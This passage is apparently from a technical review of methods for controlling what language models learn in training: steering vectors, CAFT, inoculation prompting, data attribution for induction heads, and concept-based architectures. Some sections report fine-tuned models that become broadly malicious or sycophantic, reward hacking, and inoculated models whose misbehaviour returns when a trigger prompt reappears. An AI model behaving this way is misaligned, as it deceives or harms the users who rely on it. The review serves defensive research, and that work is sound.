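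e = E[ h | evil instruction ] − E[ h | helpful instruction ].

During fine-tuning, the developer replaces h with h + αe at one layer, where α sets the strength.

It seems odd that making a model more malicious during training should make it less so afterwards. A small calculation shows why it can. Suppose the training answers express a trait with strength 1, the model itself supplies strength a, and steering supplies α. The loss is

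(1 − a − α)².

Without steering, training raises a from 0 to 1. With α = 1, the model's answers already fit the training data, so the gradient is zero and a stays at 0. When the developer removes the vector, the model no longer shows the trait. The steering strength α has to be close to 1, because with α = 0.5 the model still learns half of the trait, and with α = 2 it learns a = −1, the opposite of the trait.

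Suppose the developer instead projects this direction out, but the model can also express the trait along a second direction, with strength b. The loss becomes (1 − b)², so training raises b to 1 and the trait returns. Removal fails here because the training answers express the trait, so the model cannot fit them without it.

For the hospital marker, by contrast, removing the direction works better than adding it. Adding the marker's direction to every scan shifts them all equally, so scans with the marker still differ from scans without it, and the classifier can still use that difference. Removing the direction eliminates the difference, and the classifier can use the lesion instead. Removal therefore suits an input cue that has a good alternative, while addition suits a trait displayed in the training answers.

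Insecure code falls between the two. A malicious persona makes insecure code more likely, but a model can also learn to write it without one. Removing malice from the activations during training forces the model to learn the narrower solution, while adding malice removes the training incentive to increase it. This would explain why both methods work on the same data.

Steering also has side effects. In *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned three models on data that taught them either to flatter the user or to make things up. At the highest steering strength tested, the models still flattered in 28 to 76% of the evaluation and made things up in 70 to 95%, compared with 89 to 100% after training without steering. General knowledge scores on MMLU hardly changed. But in the smaller of two Qwen models, steering with the fabrication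 vector cut the success rate of harmful requests from 72% to 4%, a much larger change than in fabrication. With the flattery vector, the success rate in a Llama model rose from 8% to 12%.

The fall from 72% to 4% is welcome, but it shows that the vector represents more than the trait it is named after. The fall may have occurred partly because the training data had weakened the model's refusals and steering counteracted this. Each figure comes from a single training run, so the small rise in the Llama model may be noise.

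Steering is harder to use in reinforcement learning because the model has to write its own answers while the vector is active. Kaczér and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on school mathematics. Ordinary reinforcement learning raised its accuracy from 66% to 91%. With the malice vector, accuracy stayed at 66% at low strength and fell to 38% at the strength they used elsewhere, probably because a model steered towards malice seldom writes a correct solution for training to reward.

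### Why deleting part of the gradient fails

CAFT's success seems to conflict with McGrath's warning that training gets around any attempt to delete the pirate part of an update. His essay for Goodfire also shows how to take apart the gradient from one of the pirate texts. Let g be the gradient of the loss with respect to the residual stream at one token, and let feature j of an SAE have direction dⱼ and strength zⱼ there. The feature's share of the update is

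average over tokens of zⱼ (dⱼ · g).

If the pirate feature has strength 2 and dⱼ · g is −0.3, its share at that token is −0.6. A negative share means that a stronger pirate feature would lower the loss, so training will tend to strengthen it. Besides features for mathematics and pirate talk, the analysis found features for encouraging language and for phrases that begin with "So", which nobody would have chosen to teach.

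The essay gives no measurements to support the claim that deleting the pirate direction fails. Two good reasons still support the claim, and both help explain why CAFT can succeed anyway.

Deleting part of the gradient doesn't change the model's forward computation. Suppose an earlier layer computes the hospital marker and the last layer multiplies it by a weight. If the developer deletes the marker's direction from the gradient that reaches the earlier layer, that layer stops strengthening the marker. But the last layer still receives the marker as input, and its weight on the marker can still grow. *Learning to Steer, Steering to See* (2026) points out that backward-only projection in general leaves the forward computation unchanged and doesn't guarantee that later changes in the activations will avoid the deleted direction. CAFT also removes the marker from the forward computation, so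 the last layer no longer receives it.

McGrath gives the other reason, which is that pirate talk always lowers the loss on these texts. In Casademunt's tasks, by contrast, the model could fit the training data without the unwanted concept. Goodfire's essay lists CAFT among the work it draws on, and its advice not to fight backpropagation is compatible with a method that leaves the model another good way to fit the data.

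Fel and colleagues provide the best evidence on when a removed concept comes back. They built a version of the Waterbirds task with 2,066 training pictures in which the background always matched the bird. After ordinary training, the image model DINOv2 had a worst-group accuracy of 51.6%. They looked for the background's direction by comparing pictures of 64 other birds, each shown on both backgrounds.

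Projecting the background out of a layer worked about as well as training on balanced data when the network below that layer was frozen, but the background returned in two ways when the whole network could change.

- It moved to a new direction. With a penalty on the original direction only, the background's direction drifted away from the one that the penalty covered. The researchers responded by recomputing the direction during training. Doing so every 50 steps raised worst-group accuracy from about 85% to 95%.
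- It took a form that no single direction captures. After they had removed all the linear information about the background from a middle layer, a linear probe there did little better than chance. A more powerful probe still detected the background almost perfectly, and two layers later a linear probe could detect it again.

A pair of neurons shows how the second escape is possible. Let each neuron take the value 1 or −1, and let the two agree when the background is water and disagree when it is land. Each neuron is positive half of the time on either background, so neither the neurons nor any weighted sum of them has a different average for water and land. But the next layer can compute

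ReLU(u + v) + ReLU(−u − v),

which is 2 when the neurons agree and 0 when they disagree. The background is again a simple feature. CAFT removes straight directions and cannot block such a code.

Fel and colleagues also derive, for a simple linear model, how fast a blocked concept returns. The speed is proportional to the correlation between the concept and the remaining task error. If the model can fit the data using the bird alone, this error shrinks towards zero, and so does the speed. With the pirate texts, the error never shrinks towards zero. CAFT is therefore safest when the model can quickly learn a good alternative, and riskier in long training runs on data where using the unwanted concept keeps reducing the error.

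### A medical test close to the hospital marker

Fel and colleagues tested their penalty on a real shortcut in medical imaging. X-rays of a collapsed lung often also show the chest drain used to treat it, so a classifier can learn to recognise the drain instead of the disease. In their 1,152 training images, every patient with a collapsed lung had a drain and nobody else did. Ordinary training of the last layer gave 33% accuracy on the worst combination of disease and drain, and training the same layer on balanced data gave 56%.

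To identify the shortcut, the researchers trained an SAE on the image model's activations and asked a language model to rate 120 features by how likely they were to be irrelevant to the disease. The language model picked out features for drains, but also for electrodes, text printed on the image and the image's border. When the penalty used directions based on these features, some versions matched or exceeded the 56% from balanced data. Nobody had to label the drains or suspect them beforehand, so the method would suit a developer whose data contains an unknown hospital marker.

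The test still depended on good data. To turn the features into directions, the researchers used 600 further X-rays in which the disease and the drain were unrelated. The procedure used the diagnoses for these X-rays but not the drain labels. A developer who has 600 such images could retrain the last layer on them, as in the earlier bird experiments, without an SAE. The scores are also low, since guessing would get about half the patients right. They are imprecise too, because each combination had only 25 test patients, so one patient changes a score by 4 percentage points.

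### Doing the same with a prompt

Inoculation prompting, the general form of McGrath's pirate prompt, uses an instruction instead of directions in activation space. The instruction asks for the unwanted behaviour during training, and the developer leaves it out when the model is in use. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, used the sentence "You are a malicious, evil assistant". It substantially reduced emergent misalignment on three datasets, while the models still learned the behaviour they were being trained on. The logic is the same as in preventative steering, except that the prompt supplies the trait instead of the vector. Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in a separate paper with the same main title, stress that the method is easier to implement than CAFT or steering because only the prompts change.

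Anthropic has used the technique to train Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview, according to its risk reports cited in *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026). The paper also cites work in which the technique only partly protected against reward hacking, where a model in reinforcement learning earns its reward by cheating.

Kaczér and colleagues compared steering and prompting on the same data. They fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on insecure code and on subtly harmful legal, medical and security advice. In each cell below, the first number is the percentage of answers to general questions that were misaligned, which should be low. The second is the percentage of answers in the training domain that were harmful, which should stay high because it represents the specialised task a developer wants to teach.

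| Training data | No defence | Preventative steering | Inoculation prompt | Added safe data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 4.0 / 51.6 | 0.1 / 51.3 | 1.9 / 53.2 | 0.3 / 52.8 |
| Legal | 25.3 / 22.7 | 1.0 / 3.9 | 16.5 / 18.1 | 0.8 / 21.7 |
| Medical | 19.8 / 51.7 | 0.2 / 29.7 | 9.8 / 52.5 | 1.5 / 52.4 |
| Security | 26.3 / 16.8 | 1.8 / 6.2 | 17.9 / 14.7 | 1.3 / 18.2 |

On code, the data closest to CAFT's test, steering removed the misalignment without hurting performance on the trained task. On the other three datasets, it removed nearly all of the misalignment but also much of what the model was supposed to learn. The prompt interfered little with the trained task, but it reduced misalignment by only a third to a half. The prompt worked better in a 32-billion-parameter model, and it did no harm in the reinforcement learning test in which steering failed. Steering slightly improved results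 on questions in Faroese, a language the model hardly knew, so it does not hinder all new learning.

The last column matters most to a developer deciding whether to look inside the model. Kaczér and colleagues mixed in about 5% of ordinary question-and-answer data, selected by how much more probability an aligned model assigned to each answer than deliberately misaligned models did. They excluded refusals, which had made the model less coherent. Selecting the data requires several misaligned models for comparison, but only their output probabilities. Adding this data prevented misalignment about as well as steering and preserved performance on the trained task much better. All figures in the table come from single runs, but the pattern is similar across the four datasets.

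Riché and colleagues included CAFT in their comparison. To avoid the confound they had pointed out, they paired each unwanted trait with an unrelated wanted one that should also generalise. For example, one dataset gives dangerous advice about extreme sports in French, and the model should learn to answer in French without becoming malicious. Averaged over nine such pairs, inoculation prompting and preventative steering gave better trade-offs between keeping the wanted trait and suppressing the unwanted one than CAFT did. The margins of error are wide, and CAFT may have been at a disadvantage, because in some tests they kept the best of several prompts and steering vectors, but they describe only one version of CAFT. Still, the result is evidence against the idea that choosing directions inside the model gives more precise control than a sentence in the prompt.

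Prompting works only if the model can and will follow the instruction. If it refuses to write hate speech or doesn't know a cipher, the prompt won't produce the trait, and training will teach it. In three tests of this kind, prompting was among the weakest methods. CAFT did slightly better, and steering did well in two of the three. Riché and colleagues' method did well in all three. They train a small LoRA adapter on the unwanted trait alone, freeze it, train a second adapter on the real task with the first one attached, and then discard the first. The unwanted trait is again present during training and absent afterwards, but this method doesn't require finding a direction for it.

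### Suppressed behaviour that returns

A model that behaves well without the inoculation prompt may still have learned the unwanted behaviour and connected it to the prompt. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, fine-tuned models on data that led them to identify as Hitler. When training included an inoculation prompt, none of the models did so in ordinary use, but the rate was 90% when the researchers put the prompt back. Inoculation also reduced misaligned answers from 11% to 2%, but some other prompts raised the rate to 13%.

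Users could trigger the misbehavior by accident. Riché and colleagues found that an inoculated model can misbehave in response to prompts that share only a keyword or the sentence structure with the inoculation prompt, and even to its negation, "You are not a malicious, evil assistant". Their basic adapter method left no such triggers in their three tests, presumably because the adapter is removed after training and no prompt can restore it. A steering vector is also removed after training, but text that happens to activate the same direction might still act as a trigger.

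*Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) reports that the prompts which best revive the behaviour produce activations similar to those from the inoculation prompt. Even a developer who prefers prompts may therefore benefit from looking at activations, because she could use their similarity to decide which of thousands of possible prompts to test first.

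### A trait that no single example teaches

The strongest result for using a model's internals comes from a case where the developer can neither filter the unwanted trait out of the data nor inoculate against it. The open language model OLMo 3 becomes more sycophantic during preference training, which teaches a model to favour one of two answers to the same question. Fel and colleagues measured this by telling the model that its answer to a factual question was wrong and counting how often it gave in. Yet a language model that read the training pairs flagged fewer than 1% of them as sycophantic, and it flagged the rejected answer more often than the preferred one.

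The probable cause is that a large model wrote most of the preferred answers and a small one the rejected answers. The large model is more than ten times as sycophantic, and training on the contrast seems to pass on this difference even when the answers are about something else.

Filtering the data, correcting the reward and inoculation prompting all reduced sycophancy only about as much as a lower learning rate would have, by making the model learn less of everything. Preventative steering did better. The best results came from a version of Fel and colleagues' penalty that multiplies the slope ∇s · v by how strongly the concept is present:

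λ ( (∇s · v)(h · v) )².

Here s is the margin by which the model prefers one answer to the other. With the penalty, preference training left sycophancy unchanged, and the model still gained nearly all of the usual improvement on six benchmarks. The penalty also worked in models with 13 and 32 billion parameters.

Other versions of the penalty failed on the same task, including some that had worked on the birds, so a developer would have to try several and measure sycophancy after each. The result comes from a company that sells this approach, and other groups have not yet repeated it. A developer who knew the cause could instead have a less sycophantic model write the preferred answers, which requires no access to internals but means regenerating the dataset.

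## Whether pretraining can be aimed at mechanisms that transfer

Fine-tuning could not join the two separate maps that some of the small city models had formed. A developer who pretrains her own model may therefore want to influence which mechanisms form. She could choose training text to encourage a particular mechanism, or add a second objective that makes the model represent particular concepts.

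Most attempts so far focus on the induction head, which copies what followed an earlier occurrence of the current token. It is a good first target because its rule is general and researchers can detect the head automatically.

### Tracing a head back to its training text

Chen, Luo and Pan (2026), in *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, look for the training texts that make a particular head form. They start from influence functions, which estimate how a model's loss on a test example would change if one training text z counted slightly more:

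influence = −∇L(z)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(test).

Here ∇L(z) is the gradient of the loss on z with respect to the weights, and H is the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how sharply the loss curves in each direction. Multiplying by the inverse of H emphasizes the flat directions, because the weights can move further along them.

The researchers make two changes. They replace the test loss with a score f for what the head does, such as how well it attends to the right place in a repeated random sequence. They also use only the weights that belong to that head, which the subscript h marks:

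influence on the head = −∇ₕL(z)ᵀ Hₕ⁻¹ ∇ₕf.

Suppose a head has two weights and the loss curves equally in both directions, so H can be left out. The score f rises by 2 for each unit of the first weight and does not depend on the second, so ∇f is (2, 0). An XML file with the gradient (−1, 0) then has an influence of 2, while a news article with the gradient (0, −3) has an influence of 0. Training on the article would change the head's weights more than training on the XML file, but it would not affect the head's ability to match earlier tokens.

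H is far too large to compute exactly for a language model, so they approximate it. They also calculate influence only for the part of pretraining in which the heads form, because covering the whole corpus would take too much computation.

To test the scores, Chen and colleagues retrained four Pythia models with 14 to 160 million parameters. In some runs they cancelled the weight updates from the most influential texts, which made up at most 10% of the total. In others they inserted extra copies of these texts. Cancelling the updates delayed or weakened the induction heads, and adding copies made them form faster. Removing or adding the same number of random texts made almost no difference. The method also worked for previous-token heads.

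The influential texts are extremely repetitive. They include LaTeX, XML, database rows and strings of gibberish that repeat the same four letters. Texts that influenced one induction head also influenced the others, but had much less effect on other kinds of heads.

These texts mainly affect how fast induction heads form. The models eventually reached similar head scores whether the researchers deleted or duplicated the texts. In the smallest model, the heads kept getting stronger even when the researchers masked 95% of the texts during the critical period. Ordinary text apparently contains enough repetition to produce induction heads eventually.

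In-context learning, measured by how much the loss falls over the course of a text, changed along with the induction heads. It got worse when the researchers deleted influential texts and better when they duplicated them. They call this causal evidence that induction heads support in-context learning, and it is better evidence than two curves rising together. But they changed the data for the whole model, and training on repetitive text reinforces every component that uses earlier tokens, so part of the improvement may have come from other components. They accept that hidden confounders are possible. A stricter test would use the added texts to update everything except the induction heads, then measure how much of the improvement remained.

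### Generating more of the useful text

Chen and colleagues also used their findings to create synthetic data. They took the 2,000 most influential texts for the 14-million-parameter model and had a language model describe the patterns in them, then write programs that generate new texts with the same patterns. Adding these texts raised the induction score by 10 to 16% in all four models by the end of the insertion period.

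The largest model scored higher with patterns from the smallest model (0.558) than with its own patterns (0.521) or with no added text (0.508). If this holds more widely, a developer could analyze a tiny model and use the results for a big one. The scores come without margins of error, though. For models of 1 and 7 billion parameters, the researchers have only listed influential texts and have not retrained the models.

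General language modelling and factual recall were about the same with the synthetic texts as without them. This eases worries about side effects, but the stronger induction heads also brought no visible benefit on these two measures.

Developers also may not need influence scores to find such texts. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025) found in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* that two properties of the data largely determine whether induction heads form: how often pairs of tokens recur within a text, and how reliably the first token of a pair is followed by the same second token. When they kept the amount of text constant but only 30% of the passages contained a repeated pair, no induction heads formed. Developers can count repeated pairs without a model, but the main tests of influence scores compare them with random choice, which is easier to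 beat than such a count.

### Practice at copying, with equal compute

Sabry and Belz (2025), in *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough*, tried a more direct approach called Bi-Induct. They wrote text that exercises only the induction rule. In the first version, each snippet consists of 20 random tokens, a space, and the same 20 tokens again. The second version repeats the tokens in reverse order, and the third mixes the two.

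At the start of training, a snippet preceded half of the natural texts. This share fell steadily to zero by the end, averaging one snippet for every four natural texts. Models with and without snippets trained for the same number of steps of the same size, so training on snippets replaced some training on natural text. Holding total training equal is the right comparison for a developer with a fixed budget.

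The researchers trained models with 0.13, 0.5 and 1 billion parameters, each with three random seeds, and gave them two groups of tests. On 14 standard benchmarks with worked examples in the prompt, the snippets made almost no difference. The best snippet version scored 22.5% against 22.7% for natural text in the smallest model, 23.9% against 23.6% in the middle one, and 24.3% against 24.2% in the largest. However, these benchmarks could hardly have shown a benefit, because even an almost eightfold increase in model size raised the natural-text score by only 1.5 points.

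The other group had 19 simple tasks, such as capitalising a word or picking the item that comes first in the alphabet. The model has to work out the task from ten examples, so induction heads should be more useful here. The snippets made little difference in the two smaller models, but the largest model did clearly better with natural text alone.

Snippets also made the models worse at predicting ordinary text. Perplexity, the exponential of the average loss (lower is better), rose from 21.8 to about 26 in the smallest model, from 16.0 to about 18 in the middle one and from 14.1 to 14.9 in the largest. Sabry and Belz acknowledge that part of this increase may come simply from replacing natural text.

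Finally, they removed the strongest induction heads, one in each layer, and repeated the 19 tasks. For comparison, they also removed the same number of random heads. The last two columns give the change in score for the 1-billion-parameter models, relative to the intact model's score.

| Training text | Perplexity | Without the top induction heads | Without random heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural text only | 14.1 | −19.5% | −4.0% |
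| With forward copies | 14.9 | −14.5% | −2.6% |
| With backward copies | 14.9 | −12.9% | +0.7% |
| With both | 14.9 | −8.7% | −4.0% |

The model that had no special practice thus depended most on the heads. Sabry and Belz conclude that training can produce a mechanism without making the model depend on it. They suggest that early practice leads several heads to perform the same function, so that each can substitute for another.

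The warning is sensible, but the numbers are noisy. In the smallest model trained on natural text, removing random heads improved the score by 17%. After subtracting the effect of random heads in the table, the loss is only slightly larger for natural text (15.5 points) than for backward copies (13.6). A smaller loss may also mean that the model has good backups rather than no use for induction. Removing every head that copies, instead of one per layer, would help separate these explanations.

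The snippets also did not always strengthen the mechanism, although the paper's summary describes the increase in induction activity as reliable. In the two smaller models, the snippets led to induction activity in earlier layers and in slightly more heads. In the largest model, however, natural text produced the earlier and higher peaks, and 12 heads showed some copying, compared with 6 for the forward snippets. Practice at backward copying did not lead any model to develop heads that copied backward to any real extent. So the 1-billion-parameter result partly reflects data that did not produce the intended mechanism, as well as a mechanism that did not help.

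### Why the two results can both be right

Duplicating repetitive texts improved induction heads and in-context learning, while copying snippets did not improve performance on the benchmarks or the simple tasks. The results differ partly because Chen and colleagues compared models while the heads were forming, and Sabry and Belz compared them at the end of training. Sabry and Belz use "earlier" to mean that induction appears in an earlier layer of the finished model, not after fewer training steps.

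A formula from Aoyama and colleagues suggests how much this matters. It predicts the number of training tokens after which induction heads start to form:

tokens ≈ 574,000 × B^0.63 × C^0.38,

where B is the number of texts in each training step and C is the length of each text in tokens. The predictions correlated at 0.986 with the observed values in models from 50 million to 7 billion parameters, and model size made no difference. The Bi-Induct models processed 64 texts of 1,024 tokens at each step, which gives about 110 million tokens. That is only 4% of the way through training for the smallest model and roughly half a percent for the largest. Even if the snippets gave the heads a head start, it would have been over long before anyone measured the result.

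Getting induction heads to form earlier in pretraining may not improve the final model much. Aoyama and colleagues report no simple relation between when these heads form and the final loss.

The kind of text also differs. Random tokens can teach a model the copying rule but nothing else useful, whereas an XML file also contains words and structure. In Chen and colleagues' smallest model, synthetic texts worked better than natural ones when up to 50,000 were added, probably because every synthetic text is a clean example. With 100,000, natural texts worked better, and the researchers think the synthetic patterns had become too repetitive to add anything. Chen and colleagues also added texts only for a short period, while Bi-Induct kept adding snippets throughout training.

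In-context learning also means different things in the two studies. Loss can fall later in a text simply because the model predicts a surname that has appeared before, which induction heads are good at. Working out a task from ten examples may depend on other parts of the model. Aoyama and colleagues cite work by Yin and Steinhardt that attributes this ability mainly to a different set of heads. A developer who aims pretraining at induction heads could therefore reduce loss later in a text without changing performance on the tasks she cares about.

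### Brackets before English

A more successful approach is to train a model on an artificial language before any natural text. Hu, Petty and colleagues (2025) call this pre-pretraining in *Between Circuits and Chomsky*. Their languages have rules about which symbols can occur where, but no vocabulary or meaning.

The best of them uses 64 pairs of brackets. Every opening bracket needs a closing one of the same type later on, but pairs of different types may cross, so "([)]" is allowed. To check a string, one can keep a separate count for each type, adding 1 for an opening bracket and subtracting 1 for a closing one. For "([)]" the counts after each symbol are:

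| Symbol | ( | [ | ) | ] |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Round brackets open | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Square brackets open | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The string is valid if no count ever drops below zero and all of them end at zero.

Hu and colleagues chose this language for two theoretical reasons. Like natural language, it has nested links between distant symbols. Recognizing it also requires only counting, which transformers can learn in a way that generalizes to longer strings. A stricter language in which brackets may not cross also has nested links, but its general rule is harder for a transformer to learn.

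They first tried several formal languages with a 160-million-parameter Pythia model, training it on one language and then on 665 million tokens of web text. The language with crossing brackets helped most, and the stricter one came second. Both helped more than the same number of extra steps on web text. Random strings made the model worse, so not just any early training helps. The researchers also generated strings with the same frequencies of single brackets, pairs or triples but without the underlying rule, and these helped less than the real language.

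One of the languages they tried consists of a sequence followed by an exact copy, such as "123123", which is almost the same as a forward snippet in Bi-Induct. Training on this language did not reduce the loss on web text, however long the training lasted. Two groups with different set-ups have therefore found that training on pure copying prepares a model poorly for natural language.

Training a 1-billion-parameter model on about 30 million tokens of bracket strings produced positive transfer to English. The model needed 1.10 billion tokens in total to reach the loss that ordinary training reached after 1.63 billion, a saving of 33%. It was also better at telling grammatical from ungrammatical sentences.

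Too much training on brackets did harm, and the smaller model got worse at some kinds of grammatical judgement. The saving could also be smaller in a run of normal length. The 1-billion-parameter model was trained on fewer than two tokens per parameter, compared with the 20 that Sabry and Belz used, and a good start should matter most in a short run.

To find out what the model carried over, Hu and colleagues looked at its attention heads.

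1. After the training on brackets, they searched for the half of the heads that the model needed most for the brackets.
2. They trained the whole model on web text as usual.
3. They replaced the output of all the other heads with its average and measured how well the model still handled English.

The model did better with these heads than with a random half or the half not needed for the brackets. It did worse than the full model, so it also relies on the other heads for English.

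The model evidently kept using heads it had developed for brackets. That does not prove that the reuse caused the saving, because a model first trained on something useless might also keep using whatever heads it had developed. Running the same test on the models trained first on random strings or copies would show whether reuse goes together with benefit. Interpretability also played no part in choosing the brackets. The researchers chose them based on linguistics and the theory of computation, then examined the heads afterwards to explain a success they already had.

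### Selecting one of two rules

Influence scores trace one head at a time. In *Patterning*, Wang and Murfet (2026), of the research organisation Timaeus, want a general method for choosing data that will produce a given internal structure. They regard this as interpretability in reverse.

They begin by measuring how each internal quantity responds to small changes in the training data, a response they call its susceptibility. If μ is a list of such quantities and h describes the mix of data, then for small changes

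dμ = χ dh,

where the matrix χ contains all the susceptibilities. To get a desired change in μ, one runs the equation backwards:

dh = χ⁺ dμ,

where χ⁺ is the pseudoinverse of χ, which gives the smallest change of data that does the job. With a single quantity and one kind of text, this is ordinary division. If one more unit of XML raises the quantity by 2, a developer who wants to raise it by 1 should add half a unit.

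They first applied this to induction heads, in a two-layer model with 3 million parameters. They scored every token by how strongly it engages the induction circuit, then multiplied the loss on high-scoring tokens by 0, 2 or 4 throughout training. With 0, induction heads hardly formed. With 2 and 4, they formed sooner and became stronger, and with 4 there were often three instead of one or two. So a strong enough intervention that lasts long enough can change the final level of induction. In the Pythia experiments, by contrast, the models caught up.

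Their more interesting test resembles the hospital marker example. A model has to decide whether a string of round brackets is correctly nested. The training data leave out strings such as "))((", which have equal numbers of opening and closing brackets in the wrong order. A rule that checks the nesting and a rule that only compares the numbers of opening and closing brackets then both fit the training data perfectly, but only the nesting rule gives the right answer on the omitted strings.

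In theory, training should favour whichever rule leaves the weights more freedom. A quantity called the local learning coefficient, λ, measures this, and it is low if many small changes to the weights leave the loss almost the same. For two solutions with equal loss and n training examples, Bayesian statistics gives approximately

log(odds of A against B) = (λ_B − λ_A) log n.

If the two coefficients differ by 0.5 and there are 10,000 examples, the odds are 100 to 1 (10,000^0.5) in favour of the solution with the lower coefficient. Neural networks don't learn by Bayesian statistics, and Wang and Murfet say that applying the result to ordinary training is still a hypothesis.

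The plan is to add examples that raise the coefficient of the unwanted rule. The researchers measured susceptibilities in 30 trained models, including some that had learned each rule, and two types of string stood out. "Almost nested" strings, such as "(())))", are correct except for two extra closing brackets at the end. "Almost equal" strings, such as "))((((", have two brackets too many of one kind, and their running count has more closing than opening brackets for most of the string. Both rules reject both types, so the added examples give no evidence about which rule is right.

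They then trained 100 new models on each version of the data and tested them on the strings that had been left out.

| Training data | Average accuracy on the omitted strings |
|---|---|
| Original | 31.0% |
| With "almost nested" strings | 0.4% |
| With "almost equal" strings | 49.7% |

Almost-nested strings eliminated the nesting rule, and almost-equal strings made it more common. Both changed how models generalise without any data on which the two rules disagree. The developer of the hospital classifier also lacks such data when she can't find scans that show only the marker or only the lesion. Her equivalent of these strings might be scans that show both but have a faint marker, which would make the marker harder to rely on without contradicting it.

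Only one of the theory's two predictions about why this works held. The almost-nested strings raised the nesting rule's coefficient, as intended. The almost-equal strings should have raised the counting rule's coefficient, but they lowered both. The nesting rule's fell further, so the balance still shifted in the desired direction. Wang and Murfet suspect that their changes to the data were too large for a formula that assumes tiny ones.

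Removing the good rule was also much easier than securing it, since about half of the models still failed after the helpful intervention. The method also needs examples of both kinds of model, so a developer would already have one with the right rule and could use that, unless she wants to apply the same data to a larger model. Wang and Murfet have not tried this, and they note that measuring susceptibilities takes a lot of computation even at their small scale.

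### Learning to predict another model's features

Instead of changing the text, a developer can change what the model has to predict. Tack, Lanchantin and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Pretraining with Continuous Concepts*, a study from Meta, train a new model to predict the features of an older one along with the next token. The older model is GPT-2, with 124 million parameters, for which a sparse autoencoder (SAE) already exists. Their method, CoCoMix, works like this at each token:

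1. They run GPT-2 on the text and use the SAE to split its activations into features.
2. They estimate how much each feature affects GPT-2's prediction of the next token, by multiplying the feature's strength by the gradient of the loss. The features with the highest scores become labels.
3. The new model predicts these labels from its own activations, halfway through its computation.
4. It compresses its predictions into a single vector, which it places after the token's own vector. The remaining layers process both.

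The training objective is

loss = next-token loss − (λ/K) Σ log q(i),

where the sum runs over the K chosen features, q(i) is the probability that the new model gives to feature i, and λ sets the importance of this second task. If K is 2 and the model gives the two correct features probabilities of 0.5 and 0.25, the second term is λ times 1.04.

Tack and colleagues report that, at 1.38 billion parameters and 200 billion training tokens, the new model matched ordinary training with 21.5% fewer tokens. In separate runs on 20 billion tokens, they compared their method with distillation, which trains the new model to imitate GPT-2's output probabilities without examining GPT-2's features. The table gives average perplexity on three sets of text and average accuracy on five tests of common sense and simple science.

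| Model size | Ordinary training | Distillation | CoCoMix |
|---|---|---|---|
| 69 million | 61.8 / 42.7% | 58.5 / 42.8% | 58.2 / 42.9% |
| 386 million | 24.2 / 46.8% | 23.4 / 47.0% | 21.4 / 47.5% |
| 1.38 billion | 18.6 / 48.7% | 18.5 / 49.1% | 18.1 / 49.7% |

CoCoMix does best in every row, but by small margins. About 60% of the largest model's 1-point gain in accuracy comes from one two-choice test, on which ordinary training scored 50.0%, the same as chance. Most of the middle model's drop in perplexity comes from one set of passages whose last word is hard to guess.

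Training on fewer tokens does not necessarily save computation, because the method adds a vector for every token and the later layers must process twice as many vectors. With 21.5% fewer tokens, total computation falls only if computation per token rises by less than about 27%. Tack and colleagues say that their method uses more computation than ordinary training, and they compare the two at equal numbers of tokens rather than equal computation. Running GPT-2 adds further computation. The method is therefore most useful to developers who are short of text rather than computing power.

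The controls suggest that the features themselves help. Two alternatives worked less well. One inserted a blank vector after each token, which gives the model the same extra room to compute, and the other predicted GPT-2's raw activations instead of its SAE features. Choosing features by their effect on the output rather than by how strongly they activate reduced the tokens needed by 17.5%, a rare case of a causal score measurably outperforming a simpler one in pretraining. These comparisons used the smallest model.

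The most relevant test for transfer used mathematical web pages, which differ from the general web text that GPT-2 was trained on. Features from GPT-2 still helped the new model, whereas distillation fell behind ordinary training partway through. This is probably because a model can ignore features that don't help, while distillation makes it copy its teacher's mistakes. In the middle-sized model, about 6% of the features ended up with almost no weight. But the new model was both trained and tested on mathematics, so we don't know whether the features would help a model trained on one domain do better in another.

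### Concepts built into the architecture

Guide Labs, a start-up, goes further by building human-readable concepts into the model. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) describes the company's Steerling-8B, a diffusion language model with 8 billion parameters. Diffusion language models learn to fill in hidden tokens throughout a text instead of only predicting the next one.

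The company first built a system to label its training text. The system collected hundreds of millions of tags from documents, merged them into about 33,000 concepts, and marked where each concept occurs in more than a trillion tokens. During pretraining, the model has to predict these concepts as well as the hidden tokens. About 100,000 more concepts have no labels, and the model learns how to use them during training.

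A concept module sits between the body of the model and its output layer. It makes the score of each possible token a sum:

score of token y = Σ cᵢ (vᵢ · w_y) + unlabelled concepts + remainder,

where cᵢ is the strength of concept i, vᵢ is its direction and w_y contains the output weights for y. If a concept for tenancy law has strength 2 and its direction gives 0.8 for the word "landlord", it adds 1.6 to that word's score. Setting the strength to zero removes exactly 1.6. An SAE, by contrast, leaves a reconstruction error that nobody can interpret.

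All the performance figures are the company's own. Madsen and colleagues trained Steerling on 1.35 trillion tokens and report an average benchmark score within about 10% of similar-sized open models that used 2 to 16 times as much computation. In *Interpretable Intelligence*, a post on the company's website, its chief executive, Adebayo (2024), says the comparison models used 1.5 to 7 times as much data. He also claims that turning down the relevant concepts cut harmful outputs from 80% to 29%, a larger reduction than fine-tuning on 10,000 examples did.

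The benchmark comparison is weak evidence about the value of the concepts, because Steerling also differs from the other models in its data and training method. Madsen and colleagues made a better comparison by training smaller models with and without the concept module. They found that the module makes performance slightly worse, but the gap does not grow with scale. Larger models also predicted the concepts more accurately and relied more on them. If other groups confirm these results, developers could have readable concepts with only a modest loss in performance. Such confirmation would not show that the concepts make a model generalise better, which the company does not claim to have tested.

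Outside evidence on steering is less favourable. *Interpretability without actionability* (2026) examined Steerling and an ordinary Qwen model, and changed Steerling's concept strengths while it was answering. It concludes that such methods cannot correct a language model's errors, even when the internal representations are nearly perfect. The experiment intervened on models that were already trained, so it does not rule out a benefit from training with concepts.

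The concept module makes the last step, from concepts to output, readable, but an ordinary transformer still computes the concepts. Suppose the hospital classifier had a built-in concept for lesions, and every training scan with a lesion also carried the marker. The model could learn to recognise the marker and report it as a lesion. The diagnosis would then appear to rest on the right concept, but the classifier would still fail in the next hospital.

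## Whether the tools are reliable enough, and whether training spoils them

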